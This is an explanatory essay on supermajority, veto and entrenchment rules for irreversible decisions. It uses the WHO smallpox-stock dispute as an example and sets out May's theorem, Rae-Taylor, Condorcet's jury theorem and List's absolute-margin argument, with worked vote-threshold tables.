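# Supermajorities, vetoes and entrenchment for irreversible decisions

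## What the decision rules are and when a decision is irreversible

Every group that votes needs a rule for how many members must agree before it acts. The usual rule is simple majority, which requires more than half of the votes cast. For some decisions, constitution-writers, treaty negotiators and political philosophers have wanted a stricter requirement, and one reason they give is that nobody could reverse the decision. The requirement may be a larger share of the votes, the consent of a minority that could refuse, or a rule that ordinary legislation cannot change.

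The last stocks of smallpox virus are one example. Smallpox was fatal in up to 30% of cases, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are still allowed to keep the virus for research. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where each WHO member state has one vote, set June 1999 as the date for destroying these stocks. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) reports that the destruction was postponed in 1999 after the US Institute of Medicine recommended more research.

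The dispute resumed in 2011, when Iran led the states that wanted to destroy the smallpox stocks at once. They argued that the stocks might fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could make vaccines and drugs without the live virus. The United States wanted more vaccine research, and with Russia it backed a plan to wait five years before setting a date, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks*. The Assembly chose to wait three years. CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* reports that it also reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete. In 2024 member states still wanted the research to continue, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). WHO inspectors visited the American repository in April and May 2026.

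The World Health Assembly can revise a decision to keep the last smallpox stocks at its next meeting, but a decision to destroy them is final once the laboratories have complied, unless someone builds the virus anew. The WHO Constitution, printed in full in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, requires a two-thirds majority for conventions, certain agreements with other organisations and amendments to the Constitution. Other questions need only a simple majority of the members present and voting. Destroying a virus is not on the two-thirds list, so a simple majority could formally order it. However, WHO resolutions do not bind states in international law, and Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks* notes that the organisation usually seeks consensus and takes very few resolutions to a vote. The two governments that hold the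 virus could also decline to destroy it.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known general answer to how large a majority a decision should need in *The Social Contract* (1762). He held that "the more grave and important the questions discussed", the nearer the winning side should come to unanimity (Book IV, chapter 2, *Voting*). But he also held that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the margin may be, down to a single vote when the assembly has to decide on the spot. He thought the first rule suited laws and the second practical affairs, and he wanted assemblies to combine them. He required unanimity only for the compact by which people first form a state, after which the majority binds everyone else.

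Rousseau was writing about how grave a decision is, which is different from whether it can be reversed. A new tax system, for example, is a grave matter, but the next parliament can repeal it. His only guidance for questions that are both grave and urgent was to combine the two rules, and some of the hardest irreversible decisions are both.

### Who can pass a motion and who can stop it

A proposal's threshold is the share of votes it needs to pass. A supermajority is a threshold above one half, such as three-fifths or two-thirds. Under unanimity, the highest threshold, a single "no" defeats a proposal. Simple majority is neutral, meaning that neither option needs more votes than the other. Neutrality is one of the conditions in Kenneth May's theorem, which singles out majority rule. A supermajority rule gives up neutrality by favouring the status quo, the state of affairs that continues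 if no proposal passes.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an assembly of 100 seats where every member votes "yes" or "no".

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Largest "yes" vote that still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Three-fifths | 60 | 41 | 59 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 | 66 |
| Three-quarters | 75 | 26 | 74 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | 99 |

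With 100 votes cast, the number needed to block a motion is 101 minus the number needed to pass it, so each vote added to the threshold reduces the number needed to block by one. (Even simple majority slightly favours the status quo, because a 50–50 tie defeats the motion.) Every supermajority rule therefore gives a minority the power to block, which the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg calls a "minority veto". Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* gives the example of a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new electoral system. The reform won 57.7% of the vote and carried 77 of 79 districts. It failed because the government required 60% of the province-wide vote, which allowed the 42.3% who voted against it to keep the old system.

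In Schwartzberg's history, one of the earliest uses of supermajority rules was in papal elections, where they replaced a medieval ideal of unanimity that electors repeatedly failed to reach. The rules were not originally meant to restrain majorities. Whether a two-thirds rule makes action harder or easier depends on the rule it replaces. It is stricter than simple majority, but for a body that works by consensus, as WHO mostly does, actually deciding by a two-thirds vote would make action easier.

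A voting rule must also specify whether its threshold is a fraction of the members voting or of all members. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, takes a body of 100 members with a quorum of 51. If only 51 members attend and all of them vote, a rule that counts those present and voting requires 26 votes for a majority and 34 for two-thirds. A rule that counts all members requires 51 and 67. Suppose that 40 members vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 40 stay away or abstain. The proposal passes among those voting, even at a two-thirds threshold, but fails if the rule requires a majority of all members. When all members count, abstaining has the same effect as voting "no", but the member who abstains never has to defend a vote against the proposal. For an irreversible decision, whether the rule counts all members or only those voting can matter more than whether it requires a majority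 or two-thirds.

A veto is the power of one person, group or body to stop a decision that others have approved. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* gives the example of United States treaties, which need the approval of both the President and two-thirds of the Senate. If all 100 senators vote, any 34 of them can defeat a treaty. They are a blocking minority, and may be a different 34 each time. The President's refusal is a veto in the strict sense, because the Constitution names its holder in advance.

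A submajority rule lets a minority of a set size force a step, such as a delay, a referendum or a recorded vote. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, gives several examples. One-fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote, and four of the nine justices can bring a case before the US Supreme Court. The majority might simply undo what the minority has started. Vermeule's simplest remedy is to use submajority rules only for acts that are irreversible or hard to reverse, such as releasing information to the public. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to lower the threshold for a decision as well as to raise it.

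Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. Requiring a supermajority is the familiar way to do this, but constitutions also require an election between two votes, approval by two successive legislatures, or a referendum. The Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution passed Congress with much more than the required two-thirds, but it then needed ratification by 38 states. Only 35 had ratified it by the 1982 deadline, and according to Schwartzberg, it failed by seven votes in three state senates.

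Without entrenchment, a high threshold gives little protection, because a simple majority can repeal the threshold and then pass the measure. The WHO Constitution has a similar gap, since a simple majority of the Assembly decides whether to add a new kind of question to the list of those requiring a two-thirds vote.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

In one sense every act is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that a man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If irreversibility meant only this, a voting rule for irreversible decisions would cover all decisions. People who invoke irreversibility mean something narrower, but they do not all mean the same thing.

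People often call a decision irreversible when they mean that it is costly to undo. A government can tear up a motorway, and landowners can often return developed land to its earlier state if they are willing to pay. Economists use a related idea, the sunk cost, which is money that an investor cannot recover, such as the price of an advertising campaign. The cost of undoing a decision is a matter of degree, and Sunstein suggests that there may be no clear line between reversible and irreversible decisions, only a continuum. If so, anyone who drafts a special voting rule has to choose where it begins to apply.

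Other effects cannot be undone at any price. If air pollution kills 200 people in a year, no later policy can bring them back. But a loss can be permanent without being important, as when a dentist pulls a wisdom tooth or someone wrecks a refrigerator.

The remaining sense of irreversibility is the destruction of something that nothing can replace. Another refrigerator will keep the milk just as cold, but when the last tiger dies, no other animal or sum of money can make up for the loss. On Sunstein's reading, people who mourn a lost species mean that its value can't be converted into money, not that it was infinite. An irreversible change calls for special caution only if it is large and for the worse. Smallpox virus is as irreplaceable as the tiger, yet the case for destroying it rests on wanting it gone permanently.

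Drawing on these points, we can define an irreversible decision as one whose main effects nobody can later undo at an acceptable cost. The words "main effects" exclude the tennis match. The word "acceptable" requires judgement, which no definition seems able to eliminate. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also allows for judgement by counting a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough.

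Existential loss, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, belongs at the far end of all these scales. It is by definition irreversible, and what it destroys has no substitute. Unlike even the worst ordinary disasters, extinction also leaves nobody to compensate the victims or vote differently next time. Assemblies are more likely to vote on risking such a loss than on causing it, and a decision to take a risk may stay reversible for years, until the harm occurs. Keeping the smallpox virus is a smaller example. Member states can change their minds at any Assembly, but they could not undo an epidemic caused by a laboratory escape.

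That example also shows why we need to ask whether leaving things alone is irreversible, as well as whether the proposal is. On climate change, Sunstein points out that greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but the capital that firms and governments invest in cutting emissions cannot be recovered either, and a turn to nuclear power could cause permanent harms of its own. A supermajority rule protects whichever side is the status quo.

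### Precaution and the grounds for a higher bar

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to account for irreversibility in public decisions, and it has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which the 1992 Rio Declaration adopted, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the strong form, as Sunstein words it, regulation is required even if it is not yet clear that the risk is serious. Sunstein thinks the strong form is self-defeating, because the measures it demands create risks that it would also forbid. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic (2006)* proposes two narrower principles instead: pay something to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible harm later, and take special care over worst cases when catastrophe is possible.

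All these principles concern what a group should decide, but they do not specify how many of its members must agree. A supermajority rule can serve as a precaution, for instance when the motion is to clear a forest. But it makes precaution harder when the motion is to limit emissions, because the precautionary measure is then the change that needs two-thirds of the votes.

Departing from simple majority therefore needs a separate justification, and defenders offer four. The most general is that wrongly acting can be much worse than wrongly holding back, so a group may accept more mistakes of the second kind to make fewer of the first. Juries are the standard example, and even Schwartzberg, who opposes most supermajority rules, allows that a bias against acting may be justified there.

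One argument against making an irreversible decision now is that it removes the option to decide later, which matters when waiting would bring better information. If a forest is left standing this year, people can still choose to log it next year, but felling it now removes that choice. Economists have modeled the value of keeping such choices open.

Harm to a minority is a different kind of ground because it concerns who bears the loss. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes countermajoritarian institutions as limits on electoral majorities, usually meant to protect the rights or interests of minorities. A general supermajority rule may not give a small minority that protection. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking a decision takes 34 of 100 seats, so a people with 20 seats cannot do it alone. Its defenders therefore often ask for a veto assigned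 to that people by name.

The last ground is a group's fear of its own later decisions. Voters who expect to be frightened or tempted one day may want to entrench a decision while they are calm. The World Health Assembly did the opposite in 1996. Its resolution set the date for destroying the smallpox virus but, Chatham House notes, required a further vote in May 1999 to confirm the decision before anyone carried it out.

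## The case for simple majority

A higher threshold needs a special justification because the case for simple majority is strong. Simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds when a voter changes sides. On some further assumptions, it also gives each voter the best chance of getting her way. Its defenders add that requiring more votes gives power to a minority, usually one that is content with the status quo.

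### May's theorem

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that simple majority is the only voting rule that meets four conditions when a group chooses between two options. Each member can favour either option or be indifferent, and every combination of votes results in a win for one option or a tie.

The rule must be decisive, meaning it gives exactly one result, which may be a tie, for every combination of votes. It must be anonymous, so that the result stays the same if two members swap votes. It must be neutral, so that the result switches if every member switches sides. Finally, it must be positively responsive. If the options are tied and one member moves towards one of them, that option wins, and extra support never makes a winning option lose.

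The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the numbers are equal and one option wins. If every member switches sides, neutrality requires the other option to win. But the count has not changed, so the rule would give two different results for the same count. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one more vote for either side breaks the tie in its favor, and that further votes for that side cannot take the win away.

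Hansen (2009), in slides also titled *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, gives examples of rules that each fail one condition and meet the other three. Counting one member's vote twice violates anonymity. A rule under which the vote is a tie unless everyone supports the same option isn't positively responsive. Requiring two-thirds for one of the options violates neutrality.

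Suppose that 100 states vote on whether to destroy the last smallpox stocks, and that every state later changes its mind.

| | Votes to destroy | Votes to keep | Simple majority | Two-thirds needed to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 60 | 40 | Destroy | Keep |
| After every state switches | 40 | 60 | Keep | Keep |

Suppose 100 states vote on whether to keep or destroy a virus. Under simple majority, 60 states can secure either outcome. If destroying the virus requires a two-thirds majority, 60 states can still keep it but cannot destroy it. Since 34 votes to keep the virus can defeat 66 to destroy it, each vote to keep it counts for almost as much as two votes to destroy it.

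May's theorem applies only to choices between two options. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that with three or more, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. In 2011, the World Health Assembly could have destroyed the smallpox stocks at once, in three years or in five. If a third of the states had ranked the options at once, three years, five years, another third had ranked them three years, five years, at once, and the rest had ranked them five years, at once, three years, then each option would have lost to another by two to one. Many irreversible decisions involve more than two options, because waiting is nearly always possible and groups can wait for different lengths of time.

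### Choosing a rule before knowing the issues

A voter could accept May's proof and still wonder why she should care about his four conditions. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, gave her a more practical reason to favour simple majority. He imagined a committee member who has to choose a voting rule before she knows what the committee will vote on. She loses if the committee rejects a proposal she supports or adopts one she opposes. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to vote either way, that members vote independently, and that all losses are equally bad.

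He calculated that a member of a five-person committee gets her way 11 times in 16 when three votes are enough. A proposal she supports needs two more votes from the other four members, and 11 of the 16 ways they can vote provide them. The same arithmetic gives her chances under higher thresholds.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance that a proposal she supports passes | Chance that a proposal she opposes fails | Overall chance of getting her way |
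|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 (69%) |
| 4 | 5/16 | 15/16 | 10/16 (63%) |
| 5 | 1/16 | Certain | 17/32 (53%) |

Raising the threshold blocks some changes that a committee member opposes, but it blocks more that she wants. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, showed that simple majority is the best threshold for a committee of any size, a result usually called the Rae-Taylor theorem.

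The assumption that members vote independently matters a great deal. Rae noted that if three of the five members form a bloc and vote as most of the bloc prefers, each of them gets her way 12 times in 16. The two members outside the bloc then get their way only half the time, because their votes no longer affect the outcome. Simple majority therefore serves someone who expects to be on different sides of different issues much better than someone who belongs to a permanent minority.

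Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, reached a similar conclusion while reconsidering the work of the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who took unanimity as their ideal because a project that everyone accepts harms nobody. A group can err by accepting a project that does more harm than good, or by rejecting one that does more good than harm. Guttman argued that simple majority minimises the sum of these errors in a symmetric setting, roughly one where gains and losses are equally likely and of similar size. In the simplest case, each of 100 voters would either gain or lose £10 from a project. The project is worth having if at least 51 of them gain, and simple majority accepts exactly those projects. A two-thirds rule would also reject all the bad projects, but it would reject every good one that benefits between 51 and 66 people.

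Some votes are about facts rather than interests, such as whether a laboratory is safe. For these votes, majoritarians can appeal to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, simple majority is then the most reliable of all voting rules if both answers were equally likely to begin with. But if voters do worse than chance, a larger group is more certain to be wrong, and if they all copy a few opinion leaders, extra voters add little. It is hard to know whether voters meet these conditions on a question nobody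 has faced before.

### Who gains from a higher threshold

Alexander Hamilton made the classic political objection to higher thresholds while urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Each state then had one vote in Congress, and important measures needed nine of the thirteen votes. In *Federalist 22* (1787), Hamilton appealed to the "fundamental maxim of republican government" that the sense of the majority should prevail. He pointed out that a majority of states might contain only a small minority of Americans, and doubted that two-thirds of the people would let the other third manage their interests for long.

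Hamilton also objected to requiring more than a majority in general, because it lets the smaller number overrule the larger. He argued that people feel safe under such a rule because bad measures are less likely to pass, but forget how much harm can come from blocking a necessary one. James Madison added in Federalist 58 that a minority might use this power to escape fair sacrifices or to extort favours in an emergency. Their objections are just as strong when the harm is irreversible, since a minority that blocks a quarantine, for instance, may cause deaths that no later vote can undo.

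The usual reply is that minorities need protection from majorities. The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority actually protects them better. A supermajority rule can protect a minority that likes the status quo and has enough votes to block, but a minority that suffers under existing law needs to change it, and a higher threshold makes that harder. Southern senators, for example, used the filibuster, a way of blocking a bill by prolonging debate, against civil rights legislation. (Similarly, the three-quarters rule for changing catch limits at the International Whaling Commission protects either hunting or a ban, depending on which is already in force.)

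One of McGann's examples has eight voters in groups of three, three and two, and each group wants something different. Under simple majority, a proposal needs five votes, so any two groups can pass one, and the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. If the threshold rises to six, the two larger groups are the only pair that can pass anything. The smallest group can't block their deal, so it loses all its bargaining power. At seven votes, all three groups have to agree, and whatever was in place when the rule took effect will probably stay.

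McGann also proves, more generally, that raising the threshold can worsen but never improve the worst outcome a voter could be stuck with, meaning one that no coalition she joined could overturn. This is because any coalition large enough under the higher threshold is also large enough under the lower one. Someone who did not know her future position in society, and wanted above all to avoid the worst, would therefore choose simple majority. McGann thinks that majorities are less dangerous than they seem because they keep changing. A losing group can split the winning side by offering part of it a better deal. This works well where politics has many issues and several parties, but it does little for a group that faces the same solid majority every time.

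Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules mainly because she thinks they deny citizens equal respect. She argues that a democracy should presume its citizens' judgements have equal merit, including judgements of their own interests. A supermajority rule gives more weight to those who favour the status quo, which she considers an affront to the dignity of everyone else.

Schwartzberg discusses one case that is awkward for majoritarians, California's Proposition 8. In November 2008, 52.3% of voters approved the measure, which took away same-sex couples' right to marry. The state's supreme court had recognised that right six months earlier. Schwartzberg agrees that these couples had reason to object to the procedure, but she warns vulnerable minorities not to rely on supermajority rules, because such rules can block new rights as easily as they protect existing ones.

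Schwartzberg recommends "complex-majoritarian institutions" instead of higher thresholds. These can take different forms, but they must help citizens reach considered judgements through deliberation and over time. The process before British Columbia's 2005 referendum illustrates what this could involve. The province set up a Citizens' Assembly of people chosen almost at random, who spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, attended public hearings and then deliberated for another six weekends before proposing a reform. The reform was defeated by a 60% threshold, and Schwartzberg defends the assembly members' complaint about that threshold.

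An irreversible decision could require two simple-majority votes some time apart, the second like the confirming vote that the World Health Assembly scheduled for 1999. This is not strictly neutral, because opponents only have to win one of the two votes. But they still need half the votes cast to stop the proposal, and the delay gives everyone time to learn more.

### What changes when a decision is irreversible

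The legal scholar Michael Rappaport replies to the argument from May's theorem in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*. He accepts that supermajority rules privilege one option over the other, but thinks this shows only that they need a justification. In his view, democracy has to be judged by its results, and a contestable idea of equality is not a good enough reason to keep an inferior system. He and John McGinnis support a higher threshold for spending laws, to offset the influence of special interests, and for constitutional provisions, which need to be of higher quality because they last a long time and only a supermajority can repeal them. Rappaport compares such rules to the obstacles that people who tend to overeat put between themselves and food.

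Rappaport doesn't discuss irreversible decisions, but his argument about constitutions extends naturally to them. If a provision should be harder to pass because it is hard to repeal, so should a decision that nobody can repeal. The comparison with overeating is less convincing, because an overeater restrains himself for his own good, while a supermajority rule lets some voters restrain others, who may disagree about which choice is the dangerous one.

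The best threshold depends on how much worse unwanted change is than unwanted inaction. Rae's theorem treats them as equally bad, although he noted that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change. In his committee of five, if unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as unwanted inaction, a member does better with a threshold of four votes than with three. If it is more than four times as bad, she does best with unanimity. Wrongly adopting an irreversible proposal can easily exceed these ratios when the group could still adopt it next year. But if inaction causes the irreversible harm, the same arithmetic supports letting two of the five members act. Rae described a council with very restrictive voting rules as "a fine hedge against doctrinal error", on the assumption that the existing doctrine was correct.

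People can also have very different stakes in the same decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that total welfare is then highest if each person's vote counts in proportion to her stake. If a decision could leave an island uninhabitable, each islander would get more votes than someone elsewhere who would save a little money. This result does not support a general supermajority rule, which gives extra weight to everyone who prefers the status quo, however little they have to lose.

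McGann's argument is weakest for irreversible decisions. He thinks simple majority protects minorities because the losers can form a new coalition and overturn the result, but no coalition can bring back an extinct species. A minority can protect itself from an irreversible decision only by stopping it in advance, which is easier under a higher threshold if the minority has enough votes to block. But a higher threshold is worse for a minority that needs the group to act before it suffers irreversible harm.

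Even committed majoritarians make an exception for decisions that later majorities could not correct. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who want majorities to decide elections and ordinary legislation, argue in *When Should the Majority Rule?* that civil liberties and the democratic process should be beyond the reach of temporary majorities. They suggest that changing the rules that protect them should take a two-thirds vote or the approval of two successive parliaments. But two of their own examples show that a two-thirds threshold may offer little protection. Juan Perón's party won more than two-thirds of the seats in Argentina's lower house in 1946 (109 of 158), and Congress went on to impeach three of the five supreme court justices. In Hungary, Fidesz won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used that supermajority to impose a new constitution.

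Other parts of the majoritarian case still hold when a decision is irreversible. A permanent harm does not make one citizen's vote worth less than another's, so the argument for anonymity is unaffected, though supermajority rules also respect anonymity. Schwartzberg's argument from equal respect still applies too, but she allows an exception for juries and a small set of civil and political rights, where there is a moral or epistemic warrant for favouring one outcome. An irreversible loss could plausibly provide such a warrant, but only if wrongly acting would be much worse than wrongly waiting. If both errors would be irreversible and about equally bad, there is no reason to favour either outcome, and simple majority remains the best rule.

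### Equal votes and human survival

John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He argued that people in this "original position" would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal right to vote. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that the risk to humanity's survival would give people in this position reason to drop that requirement. Because they don't know which generation they belong to, they must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and they would not want those principles to have made extinction more likely. Rawls himself put meeting basic needs ahead of the basic liberties, because people cannot use their liberties unless those needs are met, and an existential catastrophe would threaten them. Porter and Gibbons cite Toby Ord's estimate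 that the risk of such a catastrophe in the next century is about one in six.

Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always the best system for reducing this risk. Voters gain little from studying politics or thinking about it carefully, and politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with quick and visible benefits. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know of a better system, but they want to allow experiments with alternatives, such as giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing legislators by lot, as long as the other basic liberties remain. They compare the choice to betting on a series of horse races with no time to study the field. A bettor who sees one colt hobble past with three legs in casts has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even though the other horses might be in worse shape.

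Porter and Gibbons call this a significant, but not necessarily decisive, reason to give up the requirement of democracy. They do not try to answer Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty, that citizens need it for their self-respect. Their proposal also has the practical problem that, as they acknowledge, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which system prevents it best, so an experiment could only test related abilities, such as how well a government plans ahead. They accept that today's democracies arguably perform better than today's non-democracies, but doubt that democratic institutions are the reason. If they are, the best available evidence favours keeping equal votes.

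Even if Porter and Gibbons are right, their argument does not support a supermajority rule, which keeps one vote per person but gives up neutrality between the options. The short-sightedness that worries them could do more damage under a higher threshold, because it would take fewer short-sighted members to block spending on protection against a distant catastrophe.

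## The case for a higher threshold when one error is far worse

Condorcet, whose jury theorem majoritarians often cite, wanted larger majorities for grave decisions. Pasquino (2018), in *Condorcet, Kelsen et la règle de majorité*, quotes a passage from the 1785 essay in which Condorcet imagines an assembly deciding whether to make a new law. Condorcet thought it better to make no law than a bad one, so he wanted a majority large enough that its decision would very probably be right. He would have let a simple majority pass laws that restore people's natural rights, but he wanted a larger one for laws that restrict them.

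Condorcet had worked out the idea in letters about criminal trials to the economist and statesman Turgot in 1771. Bolaños Guerra (2011), in *Condorcet et l’épistémologie juridique*, describes their disagreement. Turgot was content with a three-quarters majority to convict and a committee that could grant pardons. Condorcet wanted unanimity and a second court to rehear the case. He accepted that no trial can produce absolute certainty, and proposed treating the free agreement of a given number of enlightened and impartial people as the nearest thing to it. He knew that his rule would let many guilty people go free.

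The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred. Such a ratio is a judgment of how much worse one error is than the other, and on certain assumptions it determines how many votes a decision should need.

### From a ratio of harms to a margin of votes

Suppose an assembly must decide whether a third laboratory may store smallpox virus. Approving an unsafe laboratory could let the virus escape and start an epidemic, while refusing a safe one would lose the world some useful research. Each of the n voters judges independently and is right with probability p, whether the laboratory is safe or not. Before the vote, the odds that it is safe are O, where O = 1 means safe and unsafe are equally likely. A wrong approval is R times as bad as a wrong refusal.

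A voter who is right 60% of the time approves 60% of safe laboratories and 40% of unsafe ones. Her "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and her "no" divides them by 1.5. For a voter who is right with probability p, the factor is p/(1 − p). One "yes" and one "no" cancel out, so only the margin between the two sides affects the odds. If k of n people vote in favour, the margin is 2k − n. If the odds of safety were O before the vote, they are O × (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n) afterwards.

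The expected harm of approving is R times the probability that the laboratory is unsafe, and the expected harm of refusing is the probability that it is safe. Approval is therefore the better choice only when the odds of safety are at least R to 1. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

**Approve only if 2k − n ≥ ln(R/O) / ln(p/(1 − p)).**

If voters are right 60% of the time, the starting odds are even and a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the margin must exceed 6.91/0.405, or just over 17 votes. In an assembly of 101, approval takes 60 votes (59%), because 60 to 41 is a margin of 19 while 59 to 42 is a margin of only 17. An assembly of 1,001 needs the same margin of 19, which takes 510 votes (51%).

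The next table gives the smallest whole-number margin for voters of different reliability, again starting from even odds. (In an assembly with an odd number of voters the margin is always odd, so an even figure has to be rounded up by one.)

| Each voter is right | Wrong approval 10 times as bad | 1,000 times as bad | A million times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 12 | 35 | 69 |
| 60% | 6 | 18 | 35 |
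| 75% | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The required margin grows only with the logarithm of R, the harm of a wrong approval. A wrong approval that is a million times as bad requires about twice the margin of one that is a thousand times as bad. The reliability of the voters matters more. Experts who are right 90% of the time can approve on a margin of four where barely informed people would need 35.

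Franklin's ratio counts one wrongful conviction as equal to a hundred wrongful acquittals. If jurors are right 60% of the time and the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent before they vote, this ratio requires a margin of 12 votes for conviction, so a jury of twelve must be unanimous. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one requires a margin of six, or nine votes to three.

The same rule can justify approving a proposal that most voters oppose. If a wrong refusal is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong approval, R is 1/1,000 and the required margin becomes negative. An assembly of 101 should then approve with as few as 42 votes in favour. An assembly deciding whether to order an emergency vaccination might be in this position if the vaccine is cheap and harmless and the epidemic is dangerous.

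### A margin instead of a percentage

Most constitutions express a supermajority as a fraction, such as two-thirds. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, argues that a fraction is the wrong measure if the purpose is to avoid the worse error. He compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 to convict with one that votes 507 to 493. Most people would trust the unanimous jury more. But if all the jurors are equally reliable and independent, the divided jury's verdict is more likely to be right, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. With jurors who are right 60% of the time and even starting odds, the odds of guilt are about 130 to 1 after the 12 to 0 vote and about 292 to 1 after the 507 to 493 vote.

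Jurors who are right only 60% of the time ought to disagree a great deal, so a nearly even split among 1,000 of them can still be evidence of guilt, odd as that seems. If 507 vote to convict and 493 to acquit, the 493 votes on each side cancel out, which leaves 14 votes to convict and none to acquit. Condorcet had seen this, and in most of his later work he wrote of a majority of eight or twenty votes instead of two-thirds.

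List also includes the starting odds, which Condorcet's formula left out. In his example, a defendant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty before the jurors vote. If jurors are right 60% of the time and the court wants to be 99% sure, it needs a margin of 29 votes. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, a smaller jury could never convict, and a jury of 600 could convict with 315 votes.

A fixed fraction can even make a large assembly less reliable than a small one. If voters are right 60% of the time, about 60% of them will vote for a safe laboratory, so it will usually fall short of two-thirds. Its chance of reaching two-thirds is about 8% in an assembly of 101 and less than one in 100,000 in an assembly of 1,001. If the rule instead requires a margin of 18 votes, a safe laboratory passes about 59% of the time in the smaller assembly and almost always in the larger one. List proves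 that, as a body grows, any fixed margin leads it to the right answer if its members do better than chance, while a fixed fraction does so only if their reliability exceeds the fraction.

A defender of a two-thirds rule can reply with two other reasons for it, both of which List mentions. The threshold can protect a minority by letting it block decisions, and it can make a decision more legitimate by ensuring that a large share of the members endorse it. He thinks these may be good reasons where there is no independent fact for voters to discover. Whether a laboratory will leak is a question of fact, but whether the research justifies a given risk is partly a question of values, and extra votes on that question are not extra evidence in the same sense.

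The case for a margin also depends on voters being equally good at recognising danger and safety. List shows that when they are not, no single margin or fraction works for bodies of every size. The effect can be large, as the table shows for a case where a wrong approval is again 1,000 times as bad and the starting odds are even.

| Voters approve | Votes needed out of 101 | Votes needed out of 1,001 |
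|---|---|---|
| 60% of safe laboratories and 40% of unsafe ones | 60 | 510 |
| 60% of safe laboratories and 30% of unsafe ones | 51 | 453 |
| 70% of safe laboratories and 40% of unsafe ones | 62 | 560 |
| 80% of safe laboratories and 50% of unsafe ones | 72 | 667 |

The voters in the last row are too ready to approve, and a large assembly of them needs a threshold of almost exactly two-thirds. This is probably the model's best argument for a fixed fraction, and it applies to bodies whose members tend to approve whatever comes before them. The voters in the second row are cautious and approve only 30% of unsafe laboratories. An assembly of 1,001 of these voters should approve a laboratory even if slightly more than half of them vote against it.

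If each member already votes "no" unless she is very sure the laboratory is safe, because she knows how bad an escape would be, a high threshold therefore allows for the same danger a second time. To avoid this, a body using a supermajority would have to ask its members to vote on whether the laboratory is probably safe, and leave the threshold to allow for the danger of being wrong. Few assemblies give such instructions, and members might not follow them.

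### Voters who make the same mistake

Like the jury theorem, the margin rule assumes that voters decide independently, but delegates in real assemblies seldom do, because they read the same reports. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* extends the jury theorem to voters who are partly dependent and differ in reliability, but even then a vote can't reflect information that the voters lack.

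Suppose the 1,001 delegates take their opinions of the laboratory from nine inspection teams, which work independently and are each right 60% of the time. If all nine teams consider the laboratory safe, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38 to 1. Even if the delegates then vote 1,001 to 0, the odds are still 38 to 1, far short of the 1,000 to 1 that the assembly needs.

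A higher threshold does not solve this problem, because even a unanimous vote of the delegates is not enough. The assembly needs more teams or better ones. It would take 18 unanimous teams of the same quality, or four if each were right 90% of the time. Paying for a few careful inspections would help more here than amending the constitution to raise the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters.

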